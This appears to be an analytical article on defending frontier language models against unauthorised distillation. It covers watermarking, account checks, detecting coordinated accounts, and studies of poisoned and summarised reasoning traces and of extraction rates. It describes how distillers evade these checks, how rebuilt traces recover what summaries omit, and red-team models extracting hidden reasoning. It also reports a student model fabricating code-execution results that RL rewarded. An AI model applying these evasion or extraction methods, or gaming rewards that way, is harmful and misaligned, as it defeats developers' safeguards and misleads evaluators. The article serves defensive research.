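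Real tests give less clear results, because two models can favour the same words without one having learned from the other. According to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, most methods that rely on such counts produce enough false alarms for an accused company to plausibly deny distillation. Even a true match would not prove that the company collected the text itself, because marked answers could have reached it through web pages, as OpenAI's answers reached DeepSeek.

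A faint watermark does little harm to honest customers, but it does not stop anyone from training on the text, and rephrasing the text can remove it. Watermarks would be most useful for settling disputes like the one over Kimi K3.

### Checking customers and linking accounts

Developers can also make accounts harder to get. In February, Anthropic announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said distillers most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A delay or an unexplained rejection may matter more to these applicants than to a large company.

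On 20 November, OpenAI began requiring advance approval for any business that lets third parties connect directly to OpenAI's models. A company that only builds a model into its own app does not need it. New terms also ban customers from using OpenAI's models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. An approved reseller has a reason to check its customers, but the "transfer stations" that sell access to Chinese developers already break the rules.

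To find distillation requests that look harmless individually, a developer has to look for patterns across accounts. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning, which becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggested watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price.

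This method leaves the model's answers unchanged for everyone else, but it can harm customers who resemble distillers, such as a firm that processes thousands of similar documents, and people who unknowingly bought access from a banned reseller. It would also work poorly against the genuine customer questions that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude. Javaheri and colleagues think current systems probably detect campaigns only in hindsight, and consider real-time detection across many requests an important area for research.

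Companies can see more of a distributed campaign if they share what each has observed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information on preventing adversarial distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. The agencies also wanted cloud platforms and the services that combine several developers' APIs to take part, because distillers move between them when one blocks their requests.

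### Whether poisoning and summaries survive further training

Researchers had usually tested these defences by distilling a student model and measuring its performance immediately. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, argued that a serious rival would then train the student with reinforcement learning, and they tested the defences after this further training.

The researchers trained each of eight base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on the same mathematics questions by distillation or RL. They also trained the five smaller models by distillation followed by RL. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL, except for the smallest student, which had a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500.

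| Student | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen Math 7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama 8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

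Distillation beat RL for only one model, which tended to write Python code and then make up the result of running it. RL reinforced this tendency because the made-up results were often right, whereas training on the teacher's traces, which contained no code, removed it.

Javaheri and colleagues suggest why distillation followed by RL did best. Distillation heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher writes, so the student learns to spread its probability over all the teacher's approaches. RL rewards any correct answer, so the student can then concentrate on whichever approach works most reliably.

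They then poisoned the smallest student's training data with antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After RL, the students with low and mild poisoning did almost as well as the one trained on clean data. Only the strongest poisoning had a lasting effect, and at that strength the teacher performed too badly to sell. Even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

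This result is less conclusive than it sounds because the small student gained little from clean distillation, which left little benefit for poisoning to remove. Clean distillation raised the student's final average by only 1.3 points over RL alone, and its score on Minerva Math, which Javaheri and colleagues also show separately, by 3.3 points. The experiment is good evidence that mild poisoning does no lasting damage to a student, but weaker evidence that poisoned text helps as much as clean text. A test on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which gained 6.2 points from clean distillation, would have been more informative.

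They used that Llama model to test summaries. A 7-billion-parameter model summarised the teacher's traces, leaving out the full derivations, and a weak 3-billion-parameter model expanded the summaries into approximate traces. The student trained on the rebuilt traces did worse at first than one trained on the originals, but after reinforcement learning the two scored essentially the same on Minerva Math and MATH-500. Both beat a student trained by reinforcement learning alone. The main comparison excludes the easier GSM8K questions, where rebuilt traces sometimes made the student forget more.

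The same method worked with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers also had original traces for both models to compare with, and the results after RL were again similar. They had no original traces for Gemini Flash 3.6, so that test is weaker evidence. They told the three companies about the results before publishing them.

They think no defence will work well if it leaves enough information to reconstruct the reasoning. A developer could leave out more, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a distiller who wants to train on it. They make an exception for defences limited to a dangerous subject, such as Fable 5's refusal to answer many cybersecurity questions, because ordinary customers lose less.

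### OpenAI's conflicting result

Two months later, OpenAI concluded that protecting exact traces does limit what a distiller gains. It had a teacher at the level of GPT-6 Astra carry out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained two students from the same base model, one on the full traces and the other on the summaries that customers see, and gave both a small amount of RL. The table shows their percentage scores at the largest token budget, as 日本時事新聞 reported them.

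| Test | Summaries, before RL | Full traces, before RL | Summaries, after RL | Full traces, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in software such as programs used in web browsers. The student models trained only on traces of permitted work, including defensive tasks, so their scores suggest that such traces can also teach skills useful for attacks.

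The full traces clearly helped. RL reduced their advantage over summaries from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro, but increased it from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. On both tests, the student trained on summaries and then with RL beat the student trained on full traces without RL. This supports Javaheri and colleagues' main complaint, that a test without RL can make a defence look stronger than it is.

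How much text the students could write probably explains much of the remaining conflict. OpenAI's full-trace student outperformed the summary student when it could use about 520,000 weighted tokens. With about 16,000, the summary student scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0 percent to 13.6. Javaheri and colleagues limited their students to 2,048 tokens per answer. The counts are not strictly comparable, but OpenAI's results suggest that full traces would offer little benefit under the conditions of all the Oxford tests. Long traces may mainly teach a student to keep working productively for a long time, which a short mathematics test cannot measure.

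Another difference is that OpenAI trained its students on the summaries directly, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded them first. A student that learns from short summaries may learn to reason briefly, which would help with a small allowance and hurt with a large one. Expanding the summaries might reduce that disadvantage.

Student size could matter too. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that solves only about a fifth of MATH-500 may be too weak to benefit from the details that summaries omit. More RL might have closed OpenAI's gap, but this is hard to predict because the small amount OpenAI used widened one gap and narrowed the other. The best way to resolve the conflict would be to train a large student on rebuilt traces from long programming tasks, then apply as much RL as a commercial developer would use.

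The results so far support hiding traces to raise a distiller's costs, particularly for long tasks, but not to stop distillation. OpenAI has a commercial reason to justify the policy, and its test did not measure how well a determined rival could make up for the missing text.

### How much less the distillers got

Hiding a model's reasoning traces works as a defence only if outsiders cannot extract them. OpenAI tested this by having six AI models try to extract GPT's reasoning. They could see only what an outside customer could, and they adjusted their tactics as they went. Their average success rate in extracting the reasoning behind an earlier answer was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

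Both the model and its defences changed between the two measurements, so the figures do not show how much each change helped. 新智元 reported that OpenAI was also adding new protection to GPT-6 Astra. Testing that model before and after the update would show more clearly how much the protection helps.

A distiller who rarely succeeds can still collect many traces by making many attempts. If every success produces a full trace and each attempt is equally likely to work, a distiller with a 0.9 percent success rate would need about 111,000 attempts to collect 1,000 traces, the number that Muennighoff and colleagues used for s1. That is far fewer than the nearly three million requests that Anthropic says Alibaba sent Claude in a single day. But the developer would have many more chances to notice 111,000 suspicious attempts than the roughly 1,900 needed at a 54 percent success rate.

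Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods, in actual use, had reduced the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

These figures cover only hidden reasoning, so distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers and summaries at the old rate. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if distillers switched to methods that are harder to detect, the reduction would look larger than it was. Even a 99 percent cut could still leave a substantial amount. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had yielded a reasoning trace, 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek used to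 distil R1.

Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but customers may still have to pay for a blocked request. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a service handling ten million legitimate requests a day would block 10,000 of them. An agent making 500 legitimate requests to finish a task would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one false block, if false blocks occurred at random.

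### What the American government has done

In July 2026, American officials threatened sanctions against Chinese companies after OpenAI and Anthropic urged the government to act. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that technology could also address distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April and has supported more information sharing between developers and the government. The September advisory added technical recommendations, but American developers do not have to follow them.

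Congress has moved more slowly. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. On 20 November, OpenAI was still calling for a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign distillers, so the bill had evidently not taken effect. 新智元 reported that OpenAI also backed three other bills, including the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, to tighten controls on hardware exports. Tighter controls would make it harder to train a student model, even for a distiller that had already collected the text it needed.

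The October sanctions on Linwei Ding's company, Zhisuan, are not a precedent for distillation, because that case involved copied files.

### The case for a restrained response

Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI in July, argued that new legal rights over model outputs would benefit large developers more than the public. Distillation is common in the industry. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Sokhansanj also cited Nathan Lambert's point that distillation helps people train smaller models, which are often open. Frontier developers themselves learned from published research, open-source software and other people's writing, so it would be one-sided to let them stop anyone from learning from their models.

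He thought existing law fits distillation poorly. An AI system cannot be an author under American copyright law, and distillation does not copy a patented method. He also doubted that ordinary answers could be trade secrets. The closest case was *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let a company pursue a claim over the mass collection of online insurance quotes. But the quotes came from a private database, and the dispute also involved copied code.

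He saw more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people who are allowed to access information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, so breaching a developer's terms generally does not violate the Act. Using false accounts or someone else's credentials to get around a ban might. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's details to get records from a public website.

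Sokhansanj therefore wanted the government to help developers find fraudulent accounts and to protect developers from antitrust claims when they share information about distillers. He accepted sanctions as a possible tool but thought they might punish distillers more than they prevented distillation. A more forceful proposal, published in Just Security, would have the government combine several existing legal powers and escalate in phases.

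Events have weakened one part of Sokhansanj's case. He wrote that the trade secret argument would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning traces, but he saw no evidence that they were doing so. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI reported attempts to collect reasoning traces. Developers take great care to hide these traces, so they could make a stronger trade secret claim over them than over ordinary answers. They would still have to show a court evidence that they have so far kept private.

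His preference for acting against fraudulent access is easier to defend. Such action would inconvenience fewer honest developers than a general ban on learning from outputs, and CNAS (2026) points out that some companies, including OpenAI, offer business customers tools for authorised distillation. But it would do little about a Chinese company that American courts cannot reach, which is the best argument for keeping sanctions available.

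Sokhansanj also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to study whether distillation makes dangerous abilities more widely available before Congress adopted stronger measures. OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment gives some reason to think it does. But he asked whether open-weight models could already provide the same help. Answering that would require comparing models distilled from GPT-6 Astra with models distilled from one that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.3.
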